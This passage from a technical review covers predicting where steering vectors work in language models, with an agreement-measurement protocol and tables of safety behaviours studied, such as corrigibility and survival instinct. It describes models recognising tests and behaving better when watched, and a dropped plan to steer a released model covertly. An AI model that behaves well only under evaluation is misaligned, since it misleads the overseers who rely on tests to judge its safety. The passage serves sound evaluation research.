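Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands. In *Look Before You Steer*, an ICML workshop paper, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the arrangement of these features predicts how strongly one has to steer along each. They selected features related to refusal and, for each one, found the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Their main predictor was a feature's average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbors, which can be computed without running the model.

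Features with close neighbors needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between closeness and strength reached −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B but was only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen3 8B it disappeared among features that had reached the threshold. Given one easy feature and one hard one, the researchers could use the geometry to tell which was which 61 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the set-up, but they could not use it to predict how much strength a feature needed.

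Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along a crowded feature also activates its neighbors. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbors of easy features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as those of hard ones. Activating neighbors could also cause side effects, which they have not yet measured.

In one comparison, the geometry was a better predictor (correlation of −0.44) than a single steered run at a strength of 1 (−0.34). The median feature needed a strength of 3, so the run was probably too weak to be informative. A small trial should therefore cover several strengths.

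| Check | What it needs | Accuracy found or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement | Contrastive pairs | Correlation of about 0.7 with steerability in multiple choice |
| Small steering trial | A vector and 100 test questions | Estimated correlation of 0.95 with the anti-steerable share |
| First-token predictor | Many labeled steered answers | Macro-F1 of about 0.7 on new concepts |
| Logit-lens score | A known target token | Rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect |
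| Autoencoder geometry | A trained sparse autoencoder | Rank correlation of up to 0.55 in size with the strength needed, for refusal |

The accuracies concern different outcomes, so the table can't rank the methods.

### A protocol

A developer who wants to use agreement despite these limits could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the pairs, the prompt format, the layer and the token position before looking at any steering results. Use the same format for every behavior and balance the answer letters. If the layer is still open, d' can narrow the choice.
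2. Measure agreement on held-out pairs. Divide the pairs into five parts, build the vector from four, and compute its cosines with the differences in the fifth. Repeat this until each part has been held out once, and keep near-duplicate questions in the same part.
3. Shuffle the labels and repeat the measurement to find the chance level for this layer and dataset.
4. Measure an unrelated contrast in the same format, such as humorous against serious answers. If it agrees as well as the target behavior does, the format may account for the score. A high cosine between the two steering vectors is a further warning.
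5. Remove the component due to the answer letters and look for clusters among the remaining differences.
6. Report an interval for agreement, obtained by resampling whole groups of related questions.
7. Set the threshold on other behaviors. Steer them in the same model with vectors of equal length, choose a cutoff, and check it on behaviors that played no part in the choice.
8. Confirm the result with a steering trial on changed prompts, including free text and, where relevant, agent tasks. Try several strengths in each setting and apply the bound on the anti-steerable share to the worst setting, not to the average.

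Setting the threshold is the hardest step because each behavior counts as only one observation. If 12 reference behaviors pass the cutoff and all 12 turn out to be reliable, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of false passes is still 22 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent requires 59 passing behaviors, all reliable, which is more than the total number of datasets in either of the main studies. Closely related behaviors provide less evidence than independent ones.

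An unstable vector is a reason to add more pairs, and clear clusters are a reason to split the dataset. If the vector is stable but agreement stays low, the developer can run a short steering trial and, if that fails, try an optimized vector. High agreement is enough to justify running the full trial in step 8, but not enough to justify deployment.

### Safety-relevant behaviors and models tested so far

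Several behaviors in the existing studies bear on safety:

| Study | Safety-relevant behaviors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Corrigibility, myopic reward, self-awareness, cooperation with other AI systems | Llama 2 7B Chat |
| *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* | Seven sets of safety questions, five of true and false statements | Six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters |
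| Hundia and colleagues | Sycophancy, survival instinct, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward | Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters |
| Khan and colleagues | Refusal | Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters |

These models are all open and have up to about 14 billion parameters. Robertson and colleagues measured directional agreement in a 70-billion-parameter model, but mainly to choose layers. Multiple-choice questions about survival instinct or corrigibility also measure which answer a model prefers, which may differ from what it does as an agent with tools.

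Steering works in larger models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* cites Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that steering along them changed its behavior. This finding does not establish whether directional agreement predicts which behaviors can be steered in a model of that size.

Other researchers steer character traits with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to Hundia and colleagues, this work extends mean-difference steering to long responses and averages activations over all response tokens. *Steering at the Source* (2026) applies persona vectors to evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and to harmless traits such as humor. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made persona vectors rival vectors built specifically for sycophancy. If so, low agreement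 among sycophancy pairs would not rule out steering sycophancy, because a vector from a different contrast might still work.

### Steering in developers' own tests

Anthropic uses steering to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so researchers can suppress its internal representation of being tested and see whether its behavior gets worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) has a section on evaluation awareness, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses the steering experiments from that assessment.

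In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic extended the approach to automated behavioral audits and to tests of agentic misalignment, deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge.

A failed steering vector is especially misleading when it is meant to reduce a model's awareness of being tested. The model may keep behaving well because it still recognizes the test, and the developer may conclude that it is safe. High agreement among the pairs doesn't rule this out. The developer needs separate evidence that awareness has fallen, and a comparison with random vectors of the same length to check that any change in behavior isn't just caused by disturbing the activations.

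Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), quotes Anthropic's plan to limit the help its released model Fable 5 would give with developing frontier AI models in a narrow set of cases. The plan included using steering vectors and prompt changes without telling users. After strong objections, Anthropic dropped it within 48 hours and instead visibly switched users to an older model, Opus 4.8. With a hidden safeguard, users can't tell whether steering caused a poor answer, so they can't report inputs on which the vector misfires, and the developer would have to find those inputs through its own tests.
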